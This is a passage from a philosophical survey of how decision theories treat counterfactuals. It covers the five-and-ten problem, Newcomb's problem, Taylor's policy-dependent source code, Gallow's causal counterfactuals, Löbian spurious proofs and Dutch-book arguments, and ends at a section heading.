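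An outsider who reads the universe's program can fill in (5, 10) without mentioning correct reasoners. The circularity is harmless once someone supplies the table from another source, which is easy in five-and-ten because nobody disputes how the payout depends on the choice.

### The prediction in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem people do dispute it. Assume for simplicity that the predictor never makes a mistake and that the agent is rational.

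The one-boxer reasons that taking one box is rational, that the predictor foresaw this, and that the opaque box therefore contains the million. If taking both had been rational, the predictor would have foreseen that too, and the agent would have received 1,000 dollars. So the one-boxer's table gives 1,000,000 dollars for one box and 1,000 for both. The two-boxer reasons that taking both is rational, that the predictor foresaw this, and that the opaque box is therefore empty, so the two-boxer's table gives nothing for one box and 1,000 dollars for both. Each agent acts on their own table and receives the amount it lists for their choice.

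Some tables are ruled out. A two-boxer might hope that the million is there, which would make one box worth 1,000,000 dollars and both worth 1,001,000. But an agent with this table takes both boxes and finds only 1,000 dollars, because the predictor foresaw the choice. The two-boxer therefore has to expect an empty box.

Both sides accept the sentence "the predictor foresaw the rational choice", so it can't settle whether the prediction should change with the imagined choice. An agent that assumes it reasons correctly imagines choosing differently by imagining that correct reasoning returns a different answer. The prediction then changes too, and taking one box pays more. But a causal theorist thinks that correct reasoning returns "both" and that the money is in place before anyone chooses. She asks what she would get if she departed from correct reasoning now, and the answer is 1,000 dollars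 less. Insisting that she vary what correct reasoning returns begs the question, because it makes her vary the prediction, and she denies that the prediction should vary. Her insistence on keeping the prediction fixed is no stronger as an argument against the one-boxer.

A better argument would start from something the causal theorist accepts. If she expects to meet predictors, causal decision theory itself may recommend that she switch in advance to functional decision theory. *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* raises the concern that this begs the question, because once she has concluded that causal decision theory was a mistake, she seems to have no reason to trust its recommendation. The post's answer is that we always have to reason from inside some framework, and that the switch can be part of a process of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular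 judgements until the two fit together.

The argument could be accused of undermining itself, but it doesn't seem to beg the question, because the causal theorist accepted the premise before she heard the conclusion. She can also take the advice and still think that taking one box is a mistake.

### The angry squash player

Supposing that an agent is rational can also go wrong without any circularity. Philosophers often define something by a conditional. For example, they might say that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it, or that a person has a reason to do something if she would want to do it were she fully rational. Such definitions can fail because the "if" part may change the facts that the definition is about. Shope (1978) named this mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found it in the work of several epistemologists, in John Rawls's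 definition of "good", and in some versions of the ideal-observer theory.

Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, illustrates the problem with someone who has a reason to gather information. A fully informed and fully rational version of her would not want to gather any. If her reasons are defined by what that version would want, she has no reason to go to the library, even though her ignorance gives her one.

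The philosopher Gary Watson introduced the best-known case, and Michael Smith later varied it. A woman loses humiliatingly at squash and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Tubert (2016) explains in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that a fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. But if the actual player walks over, she won't be able to stop herself from swinging the racquet, so she should leave the court and calm down.

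When the agent with the two boxes assumed that it had chosen correctly, every option came out best. Assuming that the squash player stays calm gives one definite answer, and we can say what staying calm means without ranking her options. But that answer, shaking hands, is right for a different person. An agent that assumes it reasons correctly runs the same risk whenever an option would go badly because of its own failings. In her place, it would imagine walking over to the opponent with its temper under control.

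Smith replies that the ideal self should give advice rather than set an example. The adviser is fully rational but knows that the actual player isn't, so she would want the player to walk off the court. Peter Railton similarly identified a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he could consider his present situation with full information and no cognitive error.

Smith's reply suggests that decision theory should expect correct reasoning from whoever is evaluating the options, who need not imagine herself reasoning correctly in each one. An agent can reason as well as it is able to about taking the 5 without supposing that it would be a good reasoner if it took the 5.

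But the adviser needs to know how much of the agent's psychology to take as given. Tubert points out that someone's craving for pickles may give her a reason to eat some, whereas a desire to drink petrol she has mistaken for gin gives her no reason to drink it. She proposes that the adviser hold fixed what the agent is capable of and any desires that don't depend on other desires. The adviser can correct desires that depend on other desires through reasoning. If someone wants to catch the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach, and the bus doesn't go there, the adviser can ignore her desire to catch it.

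The adviser's knowledge matters just as much. An adviser who had looked into the two boxes would tell the agent to take whichever one holds the 10, but the agent cannot hear her. Using her advice as the standard would bring back the norm of picking what is in fact best. Robertson doubts that an ideal adviser must be fully informed, and suggests that in some cases the adviser could share the agent's ignorance and recognise it. Such an adviser knows only that the right-hand box is 90 per cent likely to hold the 10, so she recommends that box.

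Some philosophers reject Smith's account. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. *Swimming Upstream* argues that Smith fails to explain reasons in terms of ideal rationality, and asks which of the two explains the other. The order of explanation matters because the account could easily become circular again. If the adviser counts as rational because she recommends what the agent has most reason to do, we can't then define the agent's reasons by her recommendations.

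Robertson also has an admittedly contrived case that is harder for an agent with nobody else to advise it. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain if taken by anyone who can deliberate soundly about even a single matter. Emma seems to have an excellent reason to take it, yet any version of her who deliberated soundly would have to refuse. Robertson uses the case to challenge Bernard Williams's view that a person has a reason to act only if sound deliberation from her present motives could lead her to it, and she leaves open whether the challenge succeeds. An outside adviser would tell Emma to take the pill. Emma couldn't work this out for herself, and if she assumed that her own reasoning was correct, she would conclude that the pill would cause her extreme and eternal pain.

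### Checking the norm first

A use of the assumption is circular if nobody could state the norm, and check that the agent met it, without first ranking the options at issue.

Assuming that the agent "picks the option that is in fact best" is circular, because the only way to check whether an agent that took the left box chose correctly is to find out which box was better. Assuming that it "maximises expected utility on the evidence" has the same problem. Checking this means calculating that the left box is worth 5.50 dollars and the right box 9.50, and an agent with those figures can choose the more valuable box without the assumption. Assuming that the agent "infers soundly" is not circular, because a referee who has never heard of the boxes can check its proof line by line. The same is true of less demanding norms, such as adding correctly, being sober and having enough oxygen.

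The test also explains when the chess player in Demski's analogy reasons well. White can judge whether they are thinking clearly today from their earlier moves, or from how well they slept, without having an opinion about the queen sacrifice. But if White defines "muddled" thinking as being willing to put a queen where a rook can take it, White has judged the sacrifice before examining it.

Functional decision theory begs the question if people draw its graph to match the choice they already favour in Newcomb's problem. It avoids this if they can draw the graph without first deciding what a rational agent would do, because anyone can then run the function and check the result.

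A norm can pass and still mislead, as "keeps her temper" does for the squash player. She also needs to ask whether meeting the norm would change what the option leads to, and in her case it plainly would.

The troll's rule in *Troll Bridge* needs the same scrutiny because it depends on what counts as a dumb reason. If the troll punishes unsound logic, a referee could check the agent's proof and decide whether the bridge should stand. If the troll instead punishes any agent that crosses despite having a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, the rule is easy to apply. But calling such a crossing dumb presupposes that an agent should use proofs of this kind to judge what would happen if it crossed, and decision theorists disagree about whether it should.

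## The view that a different choice would mean a different agent

The assumption of correct reasoning keeps the agent's way of deciding fixed and varies the answer it gives. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor proposes varying the agent instead and keeping logic fixed, an approach she calls policy-dependent source code.

In her example, the robot reads that its code is "A" and then does X. If its policy had been to do Y on reading "A", its code would have been different, perhaps "B", because one program can't carry out two policies. If the robot then read its code accurately, it would have seen "B" and never "A".

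Taylor concludes that the robot's question contained a mistake. The robot asked what would have happened if it had read "A" and then done Y, but no robot that reads its own code correctly ever does this. In the world she considers instead, the robot isn't running A, so there is no contradiction when it does Y. Anyone in that world can still run A on the robot's observations and get X, just as they can here.

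A robot whose policy is to do Y on reading "A" may therefore never do Y, because it reads "B" instead, and its policy on reading "B" may be to do X. So the robot has to compare whole policies. Taylor thinks this fits best with updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that does best when judged without relying on what it has since observed.

A drawback of the proposal is that it conflicts with an assumption people normally make, that what they see at a given moment depends only on what they did earlier. Taylor calls this linear interactive causality. Her robot violates it because the code it reads depends on what the robot would do after reading it.

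A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates the same principle. A participant who would take both boxes if she saw the million will almost certainly see an empty box instead, because the predictor foresaw her choice. Such cases are rare outside thought experiments. Taylor considers the loss of the principle the main problem with her view, since it makes every analysis harder. She hopes to find simple environments where an agent can still rely on the principle, but insists that an agent can't do so when it learns its own code.

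### How far back the difference goes

Demski wrote under the post that he was "quite unsympathetic" to the idea and doubted that it solved anything. Programmers wrote the robot's code, so if the robot imagines different code but the same programmers doing the same work, the contradiction only moves back a step. Taylor answered that the earlier steps would differ too. A robot that finds it is running B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, and that something led them to do so. Tracing the causes back eventually leads to different initial conditions, different laws of physics, different random events, or a different answer to the question of which agent in the world the robot is. Such a world may be unlike ours, but it is possible, so the robot can reason about it indefinitely without reaching a contradiction.

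Demski also asked how much the agent should set aside. If it ignores both its logical conclusions and its observations, it has no reason to trust its opinions about how different programs behave. Taylor wants it to set aside its observations and keep its logical conclusions. Demski liked this because nobody had found a good way to treat logical and empirical uncertainty alike, apart from letting the agent learn from everything. He also hated it, because it felt wrong to him for the two to be very different.

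He also objected that anyone who describes an agent as a function from observations to acts already believes in some counterfactuals, because the function includes what the agent would have done on seeing things it never saw. This objection is weaker against policy-dependent source code than against a view that rejects all counterfactuals. Taylor regards a program's output on an unused sensory input as a logical fact, and she wants to eliminate only the counterfactuals that suppose such a fact to be false.

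Her proposal handles spurious counterfactuals. Even if an agent has proved that its code A outputs X, supposing that it does Y also means supposing that it isn't running A, so the proof implies nothing about what would happen if it did Y. Taylor adds that the agent doesn't need the "chicken rule", which makes an agent take a different action whenever it proves which action it will take.

*Troll Bridge* is a harder case because whether the troll blows up the bridge depends on which program the agent imagines running when it crosses. Taylor concedes that if the agent imagines its own code with a special exception that makes it cross, the troll might well count the exception as stupid and punish it.

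### A better world on the right

An imagined world can be free of contradictions and still mislead an agent about what to do. Demski imagines an agent that has chosen between left and right many times. Going left always yields 10, going right yields 5, and its code makes it go left. To consider going right, the agent must imagine a program that would go right despite that history. The most likely world containing such a program may be very different from ours, and its rewards may differ too.

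Suppose, for illustration, that in worlds where the agent goes right, right pays 5 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. Going right then seems to be worth

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5

which is more than 10. The agent goes right and receives 5, because that is what right pays in the world it lives in. The rich worlds needn't even be that common. Right looks better than left as soon as their probability exceeds 1 in 19.

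Taylor agreed that this was a problem but thought that logical counterfactuals had it too. The agent's procedure returns whichever action maximises the agent's objective, so anyone who holds the procedure fixed and supposes that it returned "right" must also suppose that going right maximises that objective. Taylor found this stranger than supposing that the agent maximises something else or isn't a maximiser. It is easy to imagine a program with other goals, or no coherent goals, and hard to imagine how going right could score higher than going left.

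Demski felt she had missed his point. He was asking whether the value of the imagined world is relevant to the decision, and he seems right that the world's strangeness doesn't settle this. In five-and-ten, a functional decision theorist supposes something impossible about her own decision function and gets the 10, while the agent at the fork supposes something possible and gets the 5.

Demski then strengthened the objection by imagining a series of programs with exceptions built in. The tenth program goes left unless it has had at least ten turns and has gone right on at most a tenth of them, in which case it goes right. If one in ten of the worlds that produce such programs pays far more than ours can, then about one of the first ten programs should live in a very attractive world. Suppose it is the tenth. The real agent starts learning to go left. Once it has gone right on only a tenth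 of its turns, going right would mean that it is the tenth program, so it goes right until that share rises again. It never learns to go left much more than nine times in ten. If left pays 10 dollars and right pays 5, this costs it about 50 cents a turn forever. Demski admitted that he was not being rigorous about how such an agent might reason.

Taylor conceded that the worlds with odd agents may be odd in a problematic way. A program with complicated goals probably came from a different process than a program with simple ones, so the more exceptional an agent's choices are, the stronger the evidence that an unusual process produced it. She compared this to the smoking lesion, a standard problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking in that case, because smoking is a sign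 of the lesion. Taylor expected her own view to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, and wasn't sure she had the right concepts to go further. Demski came to find the direction more plausible than he had at first, though he still expected it to fail because of the problem he had described.

### Which program would it have been?

Infinitely many programs do Y where A does X. Another commenter pointed out that unless something picks out one of them, there is no definite answer to what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Taylor agreed that the alternative program is underdetermined. She thought this makes no difference in most decision problems, and that in some others one can assume a family of programs. But she accepted that it leaves theoretical difficulties.

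Another commenter suggested choosing the program A′ that differs least from A, so that A′ is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The idea comes from Pearl's method of evaluating counterfactuals, which copies the causal model, keeps the background conditions the same, and changes only the variable in question in the copy. Taylor called the suggestion a specific form of her own proposal that changes the code as little as possible.

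The small edit answers Demski's worry about the fork. The world with A′ is our world with one line of code changed, so going right still yields 5 there and the agent goes left. But the edit is the kind of special exception the troll might punish. It also brings back the question of the programmers, because if the robot has causes, its code could be different only if something about the process that produced it had been different.

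The timing of the imagined edit also matters. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts by reading the agent's code. If the edit comes before the reading, the predictor sees A′ and the prediction changes with the choice. If it comes afterwards, the predictor has already seen A and the prediction stays the same. The instruction to make the smallest change doesn't settle the timing, so someone who wants to take one box can place the edit before the reading, and someone who wants to take both can place it after.

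In a later comment listing her writings on decision theory, Taylor noted that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought when she wrote the post.

### "I am the kind of agent who chooses A"

An agent could suppose only that it is a different kind of agent, without specifying a program. Schwarz suggests this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which he based on his referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. He asks why their agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood when she could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" in the problem at hand. Such agents are possible, and he doesn't see why it would matter that some of them don't follow functional decision theory. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why the agent must hold fixed that she follows their theory.

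He gives several reasons to avoid the mathematical version. One is the principle of explosion, by which an impossible supposition implies everything, so the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square. Another is that an agent who supposes the impossible presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, some of which implies that her supposition is false. She would then be certain both of that arithmetic and of the supposition it rules out, which the laws of probability forbid.

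Schwarz also points out that a function's output isn't an event at a particular time and place. If the function returned a different output in one problem, should the agent assume that its outputs in other problems would stay the same? If not, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

This generality leads to one of his counterexamples. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory implied that one should not have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So, according to the theory, he should have the child. If he had supposed only that he himself is the kind of man who stays childless, he would have held his father's decision fixed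 and could have avoided the misery.

Schwarz's other main example supports his suggestion less well. A blackmailer who predicts people extremely well, though not infallibly, threatens an agent with ruin unless she pays 1 dollar. She is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again. According to functional decision theory, she should refuse, because agents who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. But if she supposes that she is the kind of agent who refuses, she will also picture a world where the threat probably never came. Taylor's robot does something similar when it reads "A" and then considers a world in which it would not have read "A". Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises.

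He does think it makes sense for an engineer to ask which kind of agent would do best over a lifetime, but that agent need not follow functional decision theory. The engineer could build a causal decision theorist so proud that she would rather be ruined than pay. Blackmailers who knew this would leave her alone, and she would never have to assume anything unusual about herself.

Schwarz also rejects the charge that causal decision theorists imagine logically impossible cases. He says that when a causal theorist considers taking one box, she imagines that her decision function outputs "one box". This makes sense if "her decision function" means whichever function she has in the imagined case. She, too, is then imagining a slightly different agent, but one who became different too late to affect the prediction.

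### The same laws and the same past

If the laws of nature are deterministic, it is hard to see how an agent could become different at the last moment, because the laws and the initial conditions of the universe together fix every choice. For an agent to have chosen differently, it seems that either something broke the laws or the initial conditions were different. David Lewis accepted a small violation of the laws, which philosophers call a miracle. Cian Dorr accepts different initial conditions.

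Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, uses two cases adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to argue that both answers cause problems for causal decision theory. In one, an agent who is certain that there are no miracles must choose between two bets.

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take bet a. But suppose she agrees with Lewis that choosing differently would have required a miracle. If she takes a, she thinks that taking b would have involved a miracle and paid 11 dollars, which is more than the 10 she gets. If she takes b, she gets 1 dollar and thinks that taking a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. Bet b looks better whichever bet she takes, so causal decision theory recommends it. The other case replaces "a miracle" with "different initial conditions" and causes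 the same problem for anyone who agrees with Dorr.

The agent at Demski's fork makes a similar mistake. It picks the worse option on the grounds that an agent who picked it would live in a different world. Taylor's view looks vulnerable to the bet on initial conditions too, because she allows that different code might ultimately come from different initial conditions.

Gallow's solution is to hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't causally influence. A choice influences neither whether the laws hold nor what the initial conditions were, so if the agent had chosen b, there would have been no miracle and the initial conditions would have been the same. Normally, these two claims would together imply a contradiction, because with the same laws and initial conditions she chooses a. Gallow avoids the contradiction by rejecting a principle that standard theories accept: if Q would have been true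 and R would have been true, then anything that Q and R together necessitate would also have been true.

The principle fails because of how Gallow defines truth for counterfactuals. A counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it, and the variables in a correct model must be able to vary independently. Gallow needs this rule anyway, because without it a model could include "the die lands high" and "the die lands odd" as separate causes when both describe the same roll. One correct model contains the choice and whether there is a miracle. Another contains the choice and the initial conditions. No correct model contains all three, because the initial conditions and whether there is a miracle together fix the choice. Gallow's theory therefore does not settle whether the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same.

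Gallow's approach also applies to robots that read their own code, though Gallow doesn't discuss them. It is true that if the robot had done Y, its code would still have been A, and also true that if it had done Y, its circuits would still have run its code correctly, but the robot may not combine these claims. The robot also gets sensible values in five-and-ten, because a model of the choice and the payout doesn't need to include the code. But in Newcomb's problem, the choice comes too late to influence the prediction, so the robot would take both boxes. Taylor wants a single consistent world that the robot can explore without limit, whereas Gallow's theory gives the robot several partial descriptions that no single world fits.

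One of the eleven objections Schwarz (2023) raises in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* concerns the claim that the choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle. On Lewis's view, the nearest worlds where the agent takes b all contain a miracle, so her choice seems to influence whether there is one. Gallow answers that miracles also occur in some nearby worlds where she still takes a, but in a slightly different way, so whether there is a miracle doesn't depend on which option she chooses. Schwarz replies that the actual world is surely more like itself than like any world with a miracle, and that he sees no independent reason to count those other worlds as equally relevant.

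Another objection uses a looser description of the laws. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1, and a model specifies only that the laws have this form. Together, the form of the laws and the initial conditions no longer determine the choice, so one model can include all the variables. Schwarz describes a case in which this model implies that if someone had bet that a certain past event never happened, the event would not have happened. Gallow conceded that a simplification in the paper had caused the problem, and pointed to a stricter requirement in an earlier paper, that the model must also be correct in the worlds one reaches by changing its variables. Schwarz found this odd, because a world with a miracle plausibly has a different causal structure from ours.

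He also uses bets to argue that the theory's failure to give a recommendation is a problem. An agent should accept a bet that there is no miracle and another that the initial conditions are what she thinks they are. But Gallow's theory gives no recommendation if she is offered a single bet on both. Gallow called this a nice argument but remained undecided, since a bet on two things together can be foolish when a bet on each alone is fine. For example, it can be reasonable to bet that a coin won't land heads, or to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will land neither way.

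Gallow hopes someone will develop models that can include all the variables at once, but Schwarz doubts this would help. In a complete model, choosing b would require a miracle, different initial conditions, or an impossible combination of facts, and Gallow set out to avoid all three. In the robot's case, doing Y would mean that its circuits had failed, that it had been running a different program, or that A had returned something A does not return.

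## The view that the agent's own uncertainty is enough

Counterfactual nonrealists don't have to choose among these possibilities, because they deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. As Taylor describes the view in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, there are only the actions an agent takes and the observations it gets. On this view, Y seemed possible beforehand only because the robot didn't yet know it would do X.

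An undecided agent can work out from its beliefs what follows if it does X and what follows if it does Y, and choose accordingly. It reads each "if" as a material conditional. Such conditionals are useless to an agent that already knows it will do X, but an undecided agent lacks that knowledge, so it has to rely on its beliefs about how the world works. Taylor calls these conditionals ephemeral because once the agent has run its code and knows that it could only have done X, its conditionals about Y are all trivially true.

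A commenter objected that if the world is deterministic, the choice was fixed all along and an agent that thinks otherwise is mistaken. Taylor replied that this depends on the standpoint. A few days before she published the post they were discussing, she believed it wasn't yet settled whether she would write it, and afterwards she believed it was. She counted both beliefs as true. A nonrealist can stay out of this argument, since an agent can compare options as long as it doesn't know they are impossible. *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) takes this approach. Its agent has alternatives she is uncertain about, rather than "genuine alternatives" in some metaphysical sense.

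### From beliefs to a choice

Taylor turned the idea into a rule she called subjective implication decision theory. The agent works out what its beliefs imply about the result of each option and takes the one with the best result. It believes only that it runs on a certain computer, C, so that C selects whatever the agent selects, and it doesn't identify itself with any computation. It accepts that observation could prove its belief about C wrong.

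In the five-and-ten problem, the agent believes that if it selects the 5, C selects the 5, and that if C selects the 5, C ends up holding the 5 dollar bill. These beliefs imply that if the agent selects the 5, it gets 5. By the same reasoning, if it selects the 10, it gets 10, so it takes the 10.

Taylor's version of the prisoner's dilemma pays the agent 10 if a second computer, C′, cooperates, plus 1 if the agent's own computer, C, defects. C′ starts in the same state as C, follows the same rules and receives the same input, so the agent believes that C′ will do whatever C does. It therefore expects to get 10 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. A causal theorist would imagine changing C's output while holding C′'s output fixed, and would therefore defect.

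In Newcomb's problem, the agent believes that it will take only the opaque box if and only if that box contains the million. So it expects to get $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. The causal theorist's argument for taking both has no effect on this agent, because it relies on cases the agent's beliefs exclude, such as taking both boxes and finding the million.

This derivation works only if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, neither amount follows for certain, and the agent has to use probabilities conditional on its choice. That makes the theory similar to evidential decision theory, as Taylor later acknowledged. Demski thinks nonrealists should have used conditional beliefs rather than material conditionals in the first place.

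The theory can also give different advice before and after an observation. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent a million, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 10 = 499,995 dollars

Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs the agent 10 dollars, so it refuses. Taylor thought this inconsistency was related to the main weakness of nonrealism, and saw avoiding both problems as an advantage of policy-dependent source code.

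### A valid proof that the 10 pays nothing

An agent that starts out undecided can still prove a spurious counterfactual and act on it. Suppose, following Demski and Garrabrant, that the agent can read both its own program and the universe's, and that it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

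Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The system can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of it. Since P ranks the 5 above the 10, the agent takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, as any material conditional with a false "if" part is.
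5. So if P is provable, then P.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves line 5 also proves P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5. (A real search has to stop somewhere, but a bounded version of the theorem gives the same result if the limit is high enough.)

Nothing in this proof is false. The agent does take the 5, so P is true. The agent can also prove the sensible statement that taking the 10 yields 10, which follows directly from the universe's program, but it takes the 5 as soon as it finds any proof that favours doing so. Taylor describes the general pattern as a self-fulfilling certainty.

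The usual remedy is the chicken rule, which tells the agent to look first for proofs that it won't take some option, and to take that option immediately if it finds one. Suppose an agent with this rule could prove P. According to P, taking the 10 pays 0, but the universe's program pays 10 for it. Together these prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. On finding that proof, the agent would take the 10, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, then, it can't prove P. (The agent must search a little further for proofs about its own action than for proofs about payouts, or it might find P first.)

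The earlier derivation now fails at step 2. A proof of P no longer guarantees that the agent takes the 5, because the chicken rule might make it take the 10 first. To exclude that possibility, the system would have to prove that it never proves "the agent doesn't take the 10". Because an inconsistent system proves everything, that would mean proving its own consistency. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do so. No other proof favours the 5 either, so the agent takes the 10.

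If the agent's proofs are sound, it never has to act on the chicken rule. The rule only prevents the agent from proving what it will do, and nonrealism depends on the agent not knowing this. Taylor thinks nonrealists probably need the rule, though she accepts that it has problems in Troll Bridge.

### Betting against one's own counterfactuals

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski finds two ideas in Taylor's nonrealism and is surprised that she treats them as one. The first is that counterfactual beliefs are subjective. Two agents who each obey a few rules of coherence can rationally disagree about what would happen, just as they can rationally start with different probabilities. The second is that an agent should reason about an action as it would about new information. Only the first idea allows a causal theorist to hold the prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem.

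Demski argues that the first idea allows too much. If an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, a bookmaker can offer it a Dutch book, a series of bets that the agent will accept and that together lose money whatever happens.

An example with two boxes illustrates his argument. A perfect predictor puts 10 dollars in whichever box it expects the agent to leave behind. The agent thinks it is equally likely to take either box. If the agent holds the contents fixed, the left box is worth 5 dollars on average. But conditional on the agent taking the left box, that box is empty.

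Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for 2 dollars. If the agent takes the left box, the ticket pays 5 dollars minus whatever the box contains. If it takes the right box, the ticket pays nothing. The agent reckons the ticket to be worth

0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.50 dollars

and buys it. As the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers it 1 dollar to issue an identical ticket to the bookmaker. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it were to take the left box, it would expect to find 5 dollars there on average, so the ticket would cost it 5 − 5 = 0. If it were to take the right box, the ticket would pay nothing. It accepts the dollar. The two tickets cancel out, and the agent has paid 2 dollars and received 1, whichever box it takes.

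Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help the agent, because the bookmaker makes that offer whether or not the agent bought the first ticket, and the agent knows it will accept. Without the first ticket, it expects to gain 1 dollar and owe 2.50, a loss of 1.50. Buying the ticket reduces the loss to 1 dollar. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski's earlier version of the argument, uses the same device. The agent would do better if it could stop itself from accepting the second offer, but Demski assumes that it can't. An agent that used conditional expectations throughout would keep the first ticket, take the empty left box and end up 3 dollars ahead.

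The argument requires the agent to give the action a nonzero probability. If the agent had only a 1 per cent chance of taking the left box, the first ticket would be worth 5 cents, and if it were certain not to take that box, the ticket would be worth nothing. Demski accepts that differences between the two kinds of expectation become easier to defend as an action becomes less likely. This is a serious limit, because the argument does not constrain what a causal theorist believes about taking one box in Newcomb's problem if she is certain that she will take both, or what an agent believes about taking the 10 if it has proved that it will take the 5.

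The bets must also leave everything else unchanged. A commenter on the earlier version imagined an agent choosing between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. The agent goes right only when a cosmic ray strikes it, which lowers the value by another 1,000. Going right therefore has a counterfactual value of −10 but a conditional value of −1,010. The commenter pointed out that a bet generous enough to make the agent go right would give it a good reason to do so, and going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski answered by making the bets much smaller and offering the first one before the choice. In the illustration with the boxes, the first ticket has no counterfactual value for either option, so it gives the agent no reason to switch.

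Causal decision theory requires the agent to use one set of expectations before the choice and another during it, so a causal theorist could not fairly complain about the difference either. The agent bets on her actual probabilities beforehand and uses causal expectations when choosing an action, which here includes issuing a ticket. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related argument with two cases. In the first, a causal theorist makes a single choice that loses money in expectation. The second extends this to a Dutch book over time.

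Demski concludes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal. But he doesn't think an agent should calculate one from the other, because agents that do so fail in Troll Bridge. He wants the two to be equal in real situations but able to differ in some hypothetical ones, and admits he hasn't yet constructed a theory that does this.

Demski's example of learning in Newcomb's problem shows why permitting agents to have any coherent counterfactual beliefs isn't enough. One box holds 1 dollar, the other holds either 10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. An agent that holds the prediction fixed, and thinks itself equally likely to take one box or both, expects 5 dollars from taking one box and 6 from taking both. If it takes one box, perhaps as an experiment, and finds 10 dollars, it will believe that taking both would have brought it 11. It can never check this mistaken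 belief, because it didn't take both, so the belief may last forever. Demski hopes to solve this with bets that the bookmaker refunds when the agent doesn't take the action they concern.

### Leaving out what the agent thinks impossible

Perhaps an agent shouldn't need an opinion about an option it is certain it won't take. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) sets two requirements for a model of an agent that sees itself as part of the world. The model must cover everything the agent can think about, including its own actions (richness), and leave out whatever the agent considers impossible (austerity).

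They argue that the framework Leonard Savage published in 1954 meets neither requirement. Savage separates states of the world from consequences, and treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The agent has probabilities for states but not for its own acts, so the model isn't rich enough. The agent must also rank every possible function, including those it considers absurd. With two kinds of weather and three consequences, there are 3 × 3 = 9 acts, and one of them might bring nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

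Herrmann and his co-authors prefer the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which "it rains" and "I take the 10" are both propositions with a probability and a desirability. If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is their average, weighted by probability:

U(X or Y) = (P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

Someone who would rather visit one museum than another should therefore rank "one or the other" between them. The model includes only propositions that the agent thinks could be true, so an agent who thinks weather can't cause wars doesn't have to rank the possibility that it does. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* doesn't present this as an argument for evidential decision theory, since causal theorists can use Jeffrey and Bolker's framework too.

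There may still be an argument against causal decision theory here. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for some causal theorists in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss decides how often an experimenter wakes someone who won't remember earlier awakenings. Together with an earlier Dutch book for causal theorists who assign the coin different odds, it suggests that both losses occur because causal decision theory lets outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence the choice.

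A commenter found it odd to combine austerity with counterfactuals, and a defender replied that the combination was an advantage. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing 100 dollars and the other empty. After picking the empty room, she says she should have picked the other one. If the rooms' contents today are a guide to their contents tomorrow, her regret is a useful lesson for tomorrow's choice, even if it isn't a claim about what could have happened today. The defender admitted that this doesn't explain every use of counterfactuals.

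In the five-and-ten problem, austerity removes the fraction 0/0, because an agent certain of taking the 10 has no proposition "I take the 5" in its model and so needs no value for it. But an agent that has just proved that it will take the 5 leaves out the 10 on the same grounds, since austerity doesn't require the agent's certainty to be justified.

### Reasoners who misjudge what follows

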